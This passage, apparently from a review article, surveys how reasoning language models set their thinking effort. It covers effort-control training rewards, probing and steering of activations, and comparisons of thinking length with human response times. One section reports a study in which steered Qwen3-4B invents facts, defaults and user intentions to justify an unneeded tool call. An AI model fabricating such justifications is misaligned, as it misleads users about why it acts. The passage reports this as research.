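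The derivation also fails once the deduction reaches its cap, because further tokens no longer increase it. Suppose the cap in the example is 0.3. At effort 25, thinking for 3,466 tokens earns 0.65 − 0.17 = 0.48 on average, while thinking for 30,000 earns 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. A cap that low would reward very long thinking even at the lowest effort.

### What DeepSeek measured

Raising the effort from 25 to 100 increased average accuracy on eight reasoning tests from 67.1% to 76.3% and used about 2.5 times as many output tokens. Outputs got longer on every test, going from 4,600 to 11,400 tokens on AIME 2026 and from 29,100 to 86,100 on MathArena Apex, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Accuracy on MathArena Apex rose from 25.3% to 65.6%, which accounts for more than half of the average gain. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond rose by only 1.3 points.

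The measured lengths don't fit a straight line well. DeepSeek reports that efforts of 60 to 80 achieve most of maximum effort's accuracy with less than half its tokens. If length rose steadily to 2.5 times its starting value, effort 60 would use 68% of the maximum's tokens and effort 80 would use 84%. Length must therefore rise slowly over much of the range and steeply near the top.

One possible reason is that the benefit of a token falls more slowly than DeepSeek assumes. If it fell in proportion to 1/ℓ², for example, the same penalty would make the preferred length grow exponentially with effort.

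On coding tasks, agents also wrote more at higher effort settings, but in most combinations of test and agent software, their accuracy levelled off or dipped at some middle settings. DeepSeek's public service offers effort settings of 50, 75 and 100, named low, high and max.

### Other recipes

*Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, by Raschka, compares the methods that several developers have partly published. The training method for Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines, is the most like DeepSeek's. A system message gives an effort value between 0 and 1, and the penalty per token in training depends on that value, though the company hasn't disclosed the formula. For OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, the system prompt sets the effort to low, medium or high, but OpenAI hasn't explained how it trained the models to respond to these words. Raschka suspects it combined different length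 penalties with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers of the desired length.

The Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K3 with a token budget for each problem instead of a penalty per token. On a simple checkable task, a correct answer within the budget earns 1, a wrong answer within it earns 0, and any answer that exceeds the budget earns −1. The model gains nothing by being brief when it is well within the budget, but close to the limit it should guess even if the guess is almost certainly wrong.

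Moonshot first trains a max-effort version with a large budget, then lowers the budget for the high-effort and low-effort versions. It does this separately for general tasks, general agents and coding agents, which produces nine specialist models. It then trains a single model to reproduce the behaviour of all nine.

Tight token budgets can teach a model to find only short solutions. To prevent this, Moonshot alternated between training its earlier Kimi K2.5 model with and without budgets, and applied a budget only to problems the model already solved often enough. Raschka reports that this method cut token use by 25–30% with little change in test scores.

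Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models to work with or without thinking through supervised fine-tuning on examples of both. Users can also set a thinking budget. When the model reaches it, the software stops the thinking and inserts an instruction to answer. Alibaba did not train the models to answer from unfinished thinking; the ability appeared after the fine-tuning. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Ultra to do this directly by cutting example solutions at random points and keeping their original final answers.

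In all of these recipes, someone outside the model chooses the effort or the budget. AdaCtrl, the method of Huang and colleagues, trains the model to choose for itself. The model begins each answer with a tag, Easy or Hard, and a user can also impose one. During training, the model attempts each problem 16 times, and the problem counts as easy if more than 62.5% of the attempts succeed. The reward is

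reward = correctness (1 or −1) + 0.5 × tag score + 0.5 × brevity score

A tag scores 1 if it matches the success rate and 0 if it doesn't. The brevity score applies only to answers tagged Easy and falls from 1 towards 0 as the answer's length approaches that of the longest in its group. Tagging a hard problem Easy therefore loses 0.5 for the tag and gains at most 0.5 for brevity, so it brings no net gain.

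Before reinforcement learning, the 7B model tagged 82% of the AIME 2024 problems as easy. Afterwards it tagged 99% of them as hard and over 99% of GSM8K problems as easy. The paper reports reductions in length of up to 91% relative to a model that first imitated only long solutions. The model in the first table started from the same mixture of solutions as AdaCtrl but was rewarded only for correctness. AdaCtrl used 6% fewer tokens than that model on GSM8K, 16% fewer on MATH500 and about the same number on AIME 2024. Much of the larger reduction therefore came from the choice of example solutions.

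### Why more effort can still give a worse answer

Thinking Machines' *Thinking effort*, the documentation for Inkling's setting, warns that higher values don't guarantee a longer or more accurate response on every sample. The other recipes don't guarantee this either. DeepSeek's reward never compares high-effort and low-effort answers to the same problem, so it doesn't require the high-effort answer to be better. Reducing the penalty on tokens lets the model continue for a smaller expected benefit, but the model may misjudge that benefit, so the extra tokens may not be useful.

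Even if more effort always improved the odds, random variation would produce some reversals, where a model succeeds at a lower effort level and fails at a higher one. In the worked example, the chance of success is 65% at effort 25 and 84% at effort 100, so a model that makes one attempt at each level will show a reversal about 10% of the time. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, found reversals in all eight models they tested on a set of terminal tasks, but they ran each task only once per level. A follow-up with four runs found reversals at about the rate expected by chance.

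Some losses in accuracy are too large to dismiss. Huang and colleagues' 14B model scored 79.2% on MATH500 and used 3,210 tokens per answer when it chose its own tags. When they imposed the Hard tag, it scored 74.4% and used 5,321 tokens per answer.

### Training models to stop when information is missing

Some questions can't be answered because they omit a necessary fact, and a model should abstain by saying so or asking for the fact. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, tested models on such questions, including grade-school math problems with one quantity removed. Reasoning models were worse at abstaining than at answering, while versions of the same models without reasoning training tended to be better at abstaining. The reasoning models detected the missing fact within about the first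 quarter of their thinking, but kept thinking anyway.

The researchers therefore designed a reward, which they call SURE, that penalizes thinking after that point:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

The thinking has n sentences, and another language model judges which one, sentence k, is the first to identify missing information. If a model notices the gap in sentence 10, continues to sentence 40 and then correctly abstains, it earns a reward of 0.63. If it stops at sentence 12, it earns 0.92. A model could also raise its reward by mentioning the gap later, but the trained models mentioned it at about the same point as before or earlier, and their thinking became shorter.

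The researchers trained four small models with this reward and with two alternatives. The table shows average thinking tokens and the change in accuracy on answerable questions:

| Reward | Tokens, unanswerable | Tokens, answerable | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,261 | 1,055 | – |
| Correctness only | 1,170 | 1,068 | −2 points |
| Correctness and plain length penalty | 243 | 275 | −9 points |
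| SURE | 591 | 689 | −3 points |

SURE improved abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened thinking by 44%. But all three rewards improved abstention, including the one for correctness alone. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, and each reward counted abstaining on them as correct, which probably explains much of the improvement. SURE's clearer benefit was roughly halving the thinking on unanswerable questions without the large loss of accuracy that the plain penalty caused. The models had only four to eight billion parameters, and the prompt included a warning that information might be missing.

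## What the model has settled before it starts to think

A model has processed the whole prompt before it writes its first thinking token. AdaCtrl's models tag each problem as easy or hard at this point, so a model can learn to estimate difficulty before it starts work. Because most models don't write such a tag, researchers look for an estimate in the model's activations, the numbers each layer computes and passes to the next. They also test whether changing those numbers affects how long the model thinks or what it does.

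### Probes and steering

A linear probe predicts a property of a problem or response from a weighted sum of the model's activations. In R1-7B, a smaller relative of R1-32B, each layer produces 3,584 activations per token. To predict difficulty, researchers fit one weight per activation using problems of known difficulty, then test the probe on new problems. If it predicts well, the activations contain information about difficulty in a form that a weighted sum can extract. The wording of the prompt may contain the same information, so researchers also need to test how well they can predict difficulty from the text alone.

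Activation steering changes the activations while the model runs. A common method averages the activations over two groups of prompts, such as hard and easy problems, and subtracts one average from the other. The result is called a direction, and researchers add some multiple α of it:

new activations = old activations + α × direction

If this changes the output and random directions of the same size do not, the direction can influence what the model does.

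Neither probing nor steering alone shows how the model normally sets its effort. Suppose two activations, A and B, both rise with difficulty, but only A affects when the model stops thinking. A probe can predict thinking length equally well from either, but only increasing A will lengthen it. Steering can also mislead, because a direction that makes the end-of-thinking marker more likely will shorten thinking even if the model never uses that direction to estimate difficulty.

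### Difficulty and length before the first token

Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, fitted probes to 60 models. For problems from a US school mathematics competition, the probes' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.82 to 0.88 with difficulty ratings based on students' results. Even a model with half a billion parameters reached 0.82. Yet models do poorly when prompted to say how hard a problem is. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a probe trained on olympiad-style problems also correctly rates grade-school problems as easier.

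Much of the information about a problem's difficulty is in its wording. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with a predictor that used only which words a problem contained. The word-based predictor's correlation with human-rated difficulty was 0.72 to 0.74, compared with 0.83 to 0.87 for the probes.

It was harder to train probes to predict how often the model itself would solve each problem. For gpt-oss-20b, the correlation between predicted and measured success rates was 0.58 at low effort, 0.50 at medium and 0.40 at high. Each success rate came from only five attempts, so some of the error comes from noise in the measured rates.

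The same model thought longer on problems that people find harder, and Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that it does so even on problems well within its ability. That would be a form of overthinking, but they measured success with the thinking included, so the model may solve some of these problems reliably only because it thinks for a long time. Forcing it to answer at earlier points would show how much of the thinking it needed.

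The length of the thinking can also be predicted before it begins. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, used probes to predict it from the activations at the marker that opens the thinking. On MATH, the predictions had correlations above 0.8 with the actual number of thinking tokens, for models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The problems span five levels of difficulty, so a probe that detected only difficulty would probably also do fairly well.

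*Steering LLM Thinking with Budget Guidance* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses such predictions to control the length of a model's thinking. A small neural network reads the activations and estimates how many thinking tokens remain. At the start of each paragraph, the software multiplies the probability of each possible next token by the estimated chance that the model will finish within the budget if it writes that token. Suppose the model gives "Wait" a probability of 0.6 and "So" 0.4, and the chances of finishing in time are 20% and 60%. The products are 0.12 and 0.24, so "So" becomes twice as likely as "Wait". On AIME 2024, R1-32B scored 56.7% with this method and 40.0% when the software cut its thinking off, using about 2,900 tokens in both cases. Without a limit, it scored 72.6% and used 7,694 tokens.

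For R1-7B, the network's estimate at the first thinking token rose with the difficulty of both mathematics and programming problems, although the network had been trained only on mathematics. The estimate was higher when the prompt encouraged long reasoning than when it encouraged concise reasoning (p = 0.0028), so the activations reflect the instruction as well as the problem. But this network is far more powerful than a linear probe and may compute part of the estimate itself rather than read it from the activations.

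### Tool decisions before thinking

A model may also lean towards an action before it writes any reasons. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, would call a tool. They used When2Call and a selection from BFCL, tests that mix requests the available tools can handle with requests where the model should not call one. Probes predicted whether the model would call a tool, which is different from whether it needed one.

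Just before the first thinking token, the probe scored a randomly chosen tool case higher than a randomly chosen no-tool case over 90% of the time. This held for both models on both tests, and the figure was over 95% in three of the four combinations. The predictions became less accurate about 5% of the way through the thinking, then recovered to almost perfect by the end. The early prediction matched the final one in over 80% of cases.

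This shows a strong early tendency, but a decision can be predictable before the model has made it. A teacher can often predict which answer a good student will reach before the student starts the problem. Some When2Call prompts also offer no tools, so the prompt alone determines the decision in those cases.

The researchers then steered the models towards or away from calling a tool, using the difference between average activations in tool and no-tool cases. They tested 100 new examples for each direction. The table shows the results at the strongest setting, with average thinking tokens before and after steering:

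| Model and test | Steering | Decisions changed | Tokens where decision changed | Tokens where it did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | Away from tool | 49% | 537 → 741 | 208 → 477 |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | Towards tool | 62% | 420 → 735 | 158 → 156 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | Away from tool | 26% | 442 → 791 | 266 → 474 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | Towards tool | 53% | 431 → 598 | 307 → 305 |
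| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | Away from tool | 11% | 1,062 → 1,606 | 678 → 645 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | Towards tool | 21% | 542 → 568 | 261 → 365 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | Away from tool | 58% | 623 → 1,261 | 259 → 565 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | Towards tool | 79% | 716 → 959 | 709 → 819 |

Steering with a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions, so the effect doesn't come from disturbing the activations in general. Steering usually lengthened the thinking, sometimes even when the decision stayed the same. In every row, the decisions that changed were ones the model had thought about longer before any steering. These were probably close calls, which the diffusion model also predicts will be slow and easy to change.

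In its thinking, the model often gave reasons for the new decision. In one example, a user asks Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", and the only available tool sets the volume. The model normally explains that it can't play music, but under steering it reasons its way to setting the volume to 100. Two other language models classified how the thinking had changed. They agreed on 58 of the cases where steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool on When2Call, and in 53 of those the model had invented facts, default values or user intentions.

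Esakkiraja and colleagues interpret this as evidence that models can decide first and rationalize afterwards. However, they kept adding the direction while the model wrote its thinking and its answer, so the experiment doesn't isolate the state before thinking. The steering may have produced the invented reasons directly, and those reasons may then have led to the tool call. The same steering had less effect on Qwen3-4B with thinking switched off, which supports this reading. On When2Call, it changed 18% of the model's decisions away from the tool and 29% towards it, compared with 49% and 62% with thinking on. If the decision were complete before the thinking began, thinking should have made less difference.

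### Steering the speed of thinking

The first word of a model's thinking can change how long the thinking runs several-fold. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models*, noticed that R1-7B's shortest responses to MATH-500 problems tended to begin with "To" or "First", and its longest with "Okay" or "Alright". When they made the thinking start with "To", R1-7B used 5.4 times fewer tokens on average across four tests and kept 60% of its original accuracy. R1-32B used 3.3 times fewer and kept 68%. The prompt was unchanged, so the activations before that first word had not fixed the length.

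For finer control, Lin and colleagues collected a short and a long correct solution to each of many problems and extracted the main direction of difference between their activations. Because each pair solves the same problem, this direction represents a style of thinking rather than difficulty. The results for R1-32B are:

| Steering | AIME 2024: accuracy | Tokens | GPQA Diamond: accuracy | Tokens |
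|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.2% | 10,679 | 61.1% | 5,493 |
| Faster | 60.8% | 8,000 | 61.2% | 3,793 |
| Slower | 73.8% | 14,255 | 62.2% | 7,500 |
| Adaptive | 70.7% | 9,323 | 61.5% | 4,775 |

Faster thinking lowered accuracy by 8.4 points on the competition problems but didn't lower it on the science questions, where it used 31% fewer tokens. The adaptive version changes speed within a response. It measures how much the predictions of earlier layers differ from the final layer's, much as Chen and colleagues did to find predictions that settle late. When the difference jumps well above its level over the previous eight tokens, the adaptive version slows the thinking down. Otherwise, it gradually speeds the thinking up. Across four models and four tests, this raised accuracy by 1.3 points on average and used 8.6% fewer tokens.

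Probes can also help choose the effort level from outside the model. Lugoloobi and colleagues used predicted success and cost to send each MATH problem to one of two smaller models or to gpt-oss-20b at low, medium or high effort. This matched the 92% accuracy of always using high effort at about 70% lower cost. Activations therefore contain information that can improve how effort is allocated, and the models do not fully use it themselves.

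### Different paths as well as longer ones

A model's activations change with each token it writes, and researchers can treat the sequence of activations as a path through a space with thousands of dimensions. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, measured how direct this path is by dividing the straight-line distance from start to end by the distance travelled.

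Longer paths are usually less direct for purely mathematical reasons. A walker who takes random steps is typically about 10 steps from the start after 100 steps and about 100 after 10,000. Directness falls from 0.1 to 0.01 even though the walker moves in the same way. The researchers therefore removed the part of directness that length could predict, and compared six reasoning models with similar models without reasoning training.

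On competitive programming problems, correcting for length changed the reasoning models' typical correlation between difficulty and directness from −0.73 to +0.41. The corrected figure for the comparison models was −0.04. The reasoning models thus took more direct paths on harder programming problems than the length of those paths would suggest, and this pattern was already present in the first tenth of the thinking. The difference between the two groups was smaller in mathematics (+0.05 against −0.11) and almost absent in logic puzzles (+0.26 against +0.24).

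The title's claim therefore holds mainly for programming, where the size of the effect depends on the method of correction. A direct path also isn't necessarily a sign of better reasoning.

### Does the model use the difficulty signal?

A model can have relevant information and not act on it. The reasoning models that Tsvilodub and colleagues tested detected early that a fact was missing but kept thinking. To show that a difficulty signal sets the length of a model's reasoning, researchers therefore need to change the signal and see the length change with it.

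Sheng and colleagues provide the best evidence that models plan the length of their thinking before they start. They subtracted the average activations for the easiest MATH problems from those for each harder level. The four resulting vectors pointed in almost the same direction and were longer for harder problems. Adding up to a fifth of the average vector to the model's activations lengthened the thinking, and subtracting it shortened the thinking, while the final answer stayed about the same length. This steering worked at least partly by changing how likely the model was to produce the end-of-thinking marker. Moderate steering towards longer thinking also raised average accuracy on three mathematics tests by 0.5 to 2.4 points, depending on the model.

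Lugoloobi and Russell also found that steering a 1.5B model towards "easy" shortened its output but raised its accuracy. In their main example, the unsteered model repeats one word until it reaches the length limit, while the steered model writes some code and gives the correct answer. Here the output is shorter more because the model avoids a repetitive loop than because it decides to spend less effort.

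Gjølbye and colleagues found no effect on thinking length when they steered R1-7B along a difficulty direction on programming problems. Average length stayed within about 5%, and random directions gave similar results. The reported averages of 38,000 to 41,000 tokens exceed the paper's stated limit of 32,768 tokens per run. If many runs ended at some limit, steering could not have lengthened them much.

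The two results may also be compatible, because the directions differ. Before fitting their probe, Gjølbye and colleagues removed from both the activations and the difficulty ratings everything that thinking length could predict. Their direction therefore represents the part of difficulty unrelated to length, and changing it would not be expected to affect length. Sheng's team kept the part related to length, and changing their direction did affect length.

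Gjølbye and colleagues also erased all linearly readable information about difficulty, and the link between difficulty and directness remained. But they erased it from recorded activations after the model had finished. To find out whether the model relies on this information, researchers would have to erase it while the model runs and check whether harder problems still lead to longer thinking.

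## Whether thinking length behaves like human decision time

Models tend to think longer on problems that people find harder, so the length of their thinking may follow people's response times. Even a close match wouldn't show that models decide the way people are thought to, by building up evidence until it reaches a threshold, because many other processes take longer on hard problems too.

### People and models slow down on the same problems

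*The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, published in PNAS in November 2025 by Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues, compared people with DeepSeek-R1, a large open reasoning model, on seven types of problem: arithmetic in digits, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, formal logic, relational reasoning (Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carl, so who is tallest?), intuitive judgments about everyday situations, and ARC puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The study measured response time for people and thinking tokens for the model. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains that the model's running time would have depended more on the hardware than on the effort.

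Within each type, problems that took people longer also tended to take the model more tokens. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.57, so human times accounted for about a third of the variation in thinking length. The correlation between the types' averages was 0.97, but there were only seven types. Arithmetic took both people and the model the least effort and ARC puzzles the most, and such large differences can produce a high correlation even if the order in between matches only roughly.

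Averaging also raises correlations like these. *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty When Reasoning About Content* (Davidson, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,854 people each saw 15 pairs of invented social media posts and chose the post in each pair that was more likely to violate a hate speech policy. Six reasoning models judged the same pairs. For single decisions, the correlation between thinking length and human decision time was only 0.15 to 0.19. When Davidson averaged over all pairs with the same combination of slurs, it was 0.85 to 0.93. Averaging removes much of the variation unrelated to the slurs, such as differences in how fast people read.

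The pattern also has exceptions. DeepSeek-R1 used about 300 more tokens to square a number than to compute a sum and then square it, according to The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones*.

### The debate over what the match means

PNAS published three critical letters in 2026, each with a reply from de Varda and colleagues. Dujmović used an analogy between a bird and a car to argue that two systems can behave alike without working alike. De Varda and colleagues replied that their claim is about how much effort each system spends on which problems, not the steps it takes, and that the match in effort still needs an explanation.

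Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues questioned whether thinking helps the model reach its answers. When they changed the effort setting of gpt-oss-120b, its accuracy barely changed on five of six tasks. The model also wrote long thinking for problems as simple as 2 + 2. They concluded that thinking length may be a pattern learned in training rather than a response to what each problem needs. The accuracy result is weak evidence for this, since the setting hardly changed the number of tokens on many of these problems and reasoning models get nearly all of the arithmetic right.

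De Varda and colleagues replied that thinking length is linked to accuracy and follows known sources of difficulty in arithmetic. Hu and Wang tested the second point further. People are slower, for example, when a problem has three numbers instead of two or when the digits carry over. The gpt-oss models also used more tokens on the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying reliably slowed people down on problems written in digits but not on problems written in words, and gpt-oss-120b showed a similar difference. A habit of writing more after longer prompts wouldn't easily produce this pattern. But the extra tokens may just be the additional step that carrying adds to a written calculation.

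Davidson's experiment addresses the same objection by setting the difficulty in advance. When both posts contained the same slur, the slur couldn't help anyone choose between them. People then took 31% longer, and the models used 51% to 306% more thinking tokens. The task has no correct answers for a model to have memorized, and the prompts were of similar length. Davidson accepts that models may have learned a general tendency to write more about close comparisons, but even then, thinking length would still be a useful sign of which decisions are hard.

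In the third letter, Hu argued that thinking text may help to produce the answer without recording the computation behind it. De Varda and colleagues replied that the text's length can predict human time even if the text isn't an accurate record. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes work by Weiyan Shi and colleagues in which 30% to 60% of thinking steps had minimal effect on the answers to mathematics questions. If the share of such steps is similar on easy and hard problems, total length can still rise with difficulty, but it overstates the useful work.

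### Effort settings and training by imitation

Hu and Wang also tested whether the match with human time depends on the effort setting. They ran gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high effort on every task except the ARC puzzles. The correlation within a task averaged about 0.51 at every level, and the correlation between tasks was 0.89. They conclude that training fixes how a model divides its effort between problems and the setting only limits the total.

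The evidence for this is thin. Hu and Wang note that a stable correlation is uninformative if the setting doesn't change the length of thinking, and in their experiment it changed the length only modestly. Their statistical tests favoured no difference over a difference by only about 2.4 to 1. Even a large change in length could have left the correlation as it was, because they calculated it from the logarithms of token counts and times. Doubling every token count, for example, would add the same constant to each logarithm, which doesn't affect the correlation.

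Training seems to matter more. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, studied distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one's written reasoning. The average correlation between thinking length and human time was 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.34 for six models distilled from it, including R1-7B and R1-32B. Conventional models of the same sizes and families are a fairer comparison, and they averaged 0.53 when prompted to think step by step. The distilled models were more accurate than these (90.0% against 85.7%), but their thinking length followed human difficulty less closely.

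Hu and colleagues argue that a human-like division of effort comes from reinforcement learning and that imitation doesn't pass it on. But DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, reached 0.56, not far below DeepSeek-R1. The study also included no small models trained to reason through reinforcement learning alone, so it can't separate the effects of training method and model size. For the conventional models, the token count covered the whole reply, not just the thinking, which may also affect the comparison.

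The distilled models used about 2.44 times as many tokens per correct answer as the conventional ones, but this figure can only be an average. Hu and colleagues interpret it as a fixed multiplier that applies regardless of difficulty, which would have left the correlation at 0.53. The distilled models must therefore have increased their token use much more on some problems than on others.

### Visual search and everyday explanations

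Two studies from 2026 extend the comparison to new tasks. Visual search experiments measure how much longer people take to find a target with each item added to the display. A red T among black Ts stands out at once however many there are, but a red T among black Ts and red Ls takes longer to find as items are added. In *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, Wick (2026) gave such displays to models that can read images and compared how many thinking tokens they used with results from about 76,000 human trials.

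GPT-5.5 behaved much like people. The length of its thinking stayed flat in the easy search and grew by 5.0 tokens per item in the hard one when the target was present. Across 16 combinations of search type, display size and target presence, the length of its thinking correlated with the time people took at 0.73. For Claude Opus 4.8, the correlation was only 0.21. Claude typically wrote about five tokens per display, yet it was right 98% of the time in the hard search with 32 items. A model processes the whole image before it writes anything, so a task that takes people time may need no thinking.

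People also take longer to establish that a target is missing, because they have to check more of the display. Each item in the hard search added 9.2 milliseconds when the target was present and 25.7 when it was absent. GPT-5.5 showed the reverse pattern, using 5.0 tokens per item when the target was present and 2.9 when it was absent. Wick concludes that models do not check the items one by one as people do. But the reversal depends on the display. In a second experiment, where every letter was black and the target was a T among Ls, GPT-5.5 followed the human pattern, using 3.8 tokens per item when the target was present and 12.5 when it was absent.

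Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, had 120 people choose the better of two explanations for a pair of events. In one problem, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The better explanation is that Alec's phone rang during a performance. Unlike syllogisms, these stories have no form that can reveal how hard they are, so a model can't rely on learned rules about which forms need long reasoning.

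After a correction for problem length, the correlation between human time and thinking tokens ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 across seven reasoning models. The correlations would have been hard to interpret without this correction, because problem length alone had a correlation of 0.67 with human time. DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.33 and the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.20, but this difference could be due to chance. When Arthur averaged 25 runs of gpt-oss-20b with more random sampling, the model's correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55. Single runs therefore probably understate how closely a model's typical thinking length follows human time.

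### Who keeps working on a hard problem

*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes registering difficulty from allocating further work. A system registers difficulty if it spends longer on harder problems. Allocation is about which attempts it continues once it is struggling. Two students may both register difficulty by spending longer on the hard questions in an exam, but they allocate work differently if one gives up on a question after a few minutes while the other works on it until the end.

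Wang reanalysed the data that de Varda and colleagues had released, using a regression of this form:

log(duration) = constant for the problem + β × (1 if correct, otherwise 0)

Each problem has its own constant, which absorbs its difficulty. The coefficient β then compares successful and failed attempts at the same problem. A β of 0.24, for example, means that successful attempts last e^0.24 ≈ 1.27 times as long as failed ones. Separate regressions for people and for six reasoning models give these differences:

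| Task | People: successful attempts | Models: successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| ARC puzzles | 27% longer | 21% shorter |
| Intuitive judgments | 11% longer | 28% shorter |
| Relational reasoning | 52% longer | 36% longer |

The contrast between people and models is clearest on the ARC puzzles. People who solved a puzzle had usually worked on it longer than those who failed, while models had usually thought longer when they failed. The intuitive judgments show the same pattern, though the difference among people may be due to chance. In relational reasoning, successful attempts were longer for both people and models. A joint regression on the problems they shared instead found that models' successful attempts were shorter than their failed ones, but each model made only five to eight errors on this task.

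On any one ARC puzzle, the people who succeed take longer than those who fail. A simple comparison of all correct and incorrect human attempts would miss this. People solve easy puzzles quickly and often, which lowers the average time of correct attempts and nearly cancels out the difference.

Some of the people who failed seem to have given up early, while others worked for a long time. The typical person made 16 changes to the grid in the fastest quarter of failed attempts, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter. Adjusting for the number of changes roughly halved the difference between successful and failed attempts.

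The language models' failed attempts contained more phrases such as "wait" and "hmm" on the ARC puzzles and more repeated wording in relational reasoning, even after a correction for length. This suggests that the models often continued without making progress. The diffusion model also produces slow errors if the drift rate varies between attempts, so the language models' pattern doesn't require an unusual stopping rule. The human pattern is harder to fit because the basic diffusion model has no option to give up.

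The data include only one attempt by each model at each problem, so the figures compare different models. If a puzzle is especially hard for one model, that model will tend to think longer and fail, even if it stops by the same rule as the others. Wang proposes running the same model on the same problem many times with randomly assigned token budgets. If accuracy rises with the budget, long failed attempts may be justified by the additional successes, but if it levels off, the extra thinking is wasted.

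### Counting letters as a test of evidence accumulation

*Counting on Thinking* (Xue, Wilson and Xiong, 2026) uses a task that, unlike the previous tasks, shows how much each piece of evidence contributes to the answer. A model receives one letter per conversation turn and must say which of two target letters appeared more often. In the standard version it sees 40 letters, such as 22 As and 18 Bs. A solver needs only a single running total that goes up by one for each A and down by one for each B. After the last letter, the model answered either directly or after thinking, with the same preceding conversation in both cases.

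They then estimated the weight of each position in the sequence:

y = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀x₄₀ + error

Here y is how strongly the model favours A over B at the end, and xᵢ is 1 if the letter at position i is A, −1 if it is B and 0 if it is neither. The constant b captures any general preference for one letter. The researchers fitted the weights to many sequences with ridge regression, which penalizes large weights so that chance patterns have less influence. The fitted weights are called the integration kernel. Correct counting gives every position the same weight.

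Suppose the 40 letters are 22 As and 18 Bs, with 4 As and 6 Bs in the last ten. If every position has a weight of 0.1, the total is 0.1 × (22 − 18) = 0.4, and the model correctly favours A. If the first 30 positions have no weight and the last ten each have a weight of 0.4, the total is 0.4 × (4 − 6) = −0.8, and the model favours B.

The direct answers of the seven tested models resembled the second case. The last few letters had by far the most weight, the first letter had a little, and most of the others had almost none. This emphasis on the latest evidence is called recency. On average, the models gave the correct answer about the same probability as random guessing would. They did worse on longer sequences, even though the counts differed more.

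After thinking, the models were much more accurate and the weights were nearly uniform. In the examples the researchers inspected, the models went through the letters again, wrote down counts, and used them to answer. This suggests that thinking builds a total the models did not have before. But the researchers didn't check whether the activations already contained a running total, so thinking may instead make an existing total easier to use.

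The number of thinking tokens rose sharply with the number of letters and fell only slightly when the difference between the counts was larger. But in the dot task, clearer evidence shortens decisions considerably. Because the letter question concerns all of the letters, a model that recounts the list has to go through all of it, however clear the majority is. The letter task therefore tests how a model combines evidence but reveals little about a threshold.

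Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Thinking*, found a similar pattern on tasks where a model must track a changing state, such as whether a switch is on or off after a series of presses. Models thought longer when there were more changes to follow, but not when there were more possible states.

Xue and colleagues also tested whether the direct answers improve with practice. The models played ten games of 20 letters in one conversation, without thinking, and received only right-or-wrong feedback after each answer. Over the ten games, they assigned less probability to the correct answer and relied more on the last letter. They also became more confident, concentrating more of their probability on a single response. The conversation grew longer as feedback accumulated, which may have contributed to these changes. The study included no human participants, and all the models were fairly small,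 so larger models may count better without thinking.

### Gathering evidence and using it

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, compared people and models on a task that requires accumulating evidence. Each game has four buttons. One shows red 90% of the time and the other three show red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then says which one is biased. Each red from a button multiplies the odds that it is the biased one by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each green divides them by 5, so one green outweighs two reds.

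A player can fail by pressing uninformative buttons or by drawing the wrong conclusion from the results. To separate these errors, the researchers calculated how often an ideal reasoner would succeed with the evidence each player had collected. The gap between this success rate and the best possible score measures the loss from poor button choices, and the gap between it and the player's actual score measures the loss from poor inference.

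People found the biased button in about 61% of games, and the best possible player would find it in 67.8%. Raising effort from low to high in eight models reduced the loss from poor inference by 10.9 percentage points, but the loss from poor sampling by only 3.0. Several models drew conclusions at least as well as people did, but every model was worse than people at choosing which evidence to gather.

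The models spent more effort on choosing buttons than on the final decision, although thinking helped the final decision more. At high effort, gpt-oss-20b used about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens on choosing buttons and 2,000 to 5,000 on the final decision. Guiomar and colleagues also fitted a model with a memory parameter, which determines whether early or late evidence has more influence. In these fits, extended reasoning made the language models accumulate evidence more like people do. Together with the letter-counting results, this suggests that thinking helps models combine the evidence they already have.

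### What a correlation with human time can show

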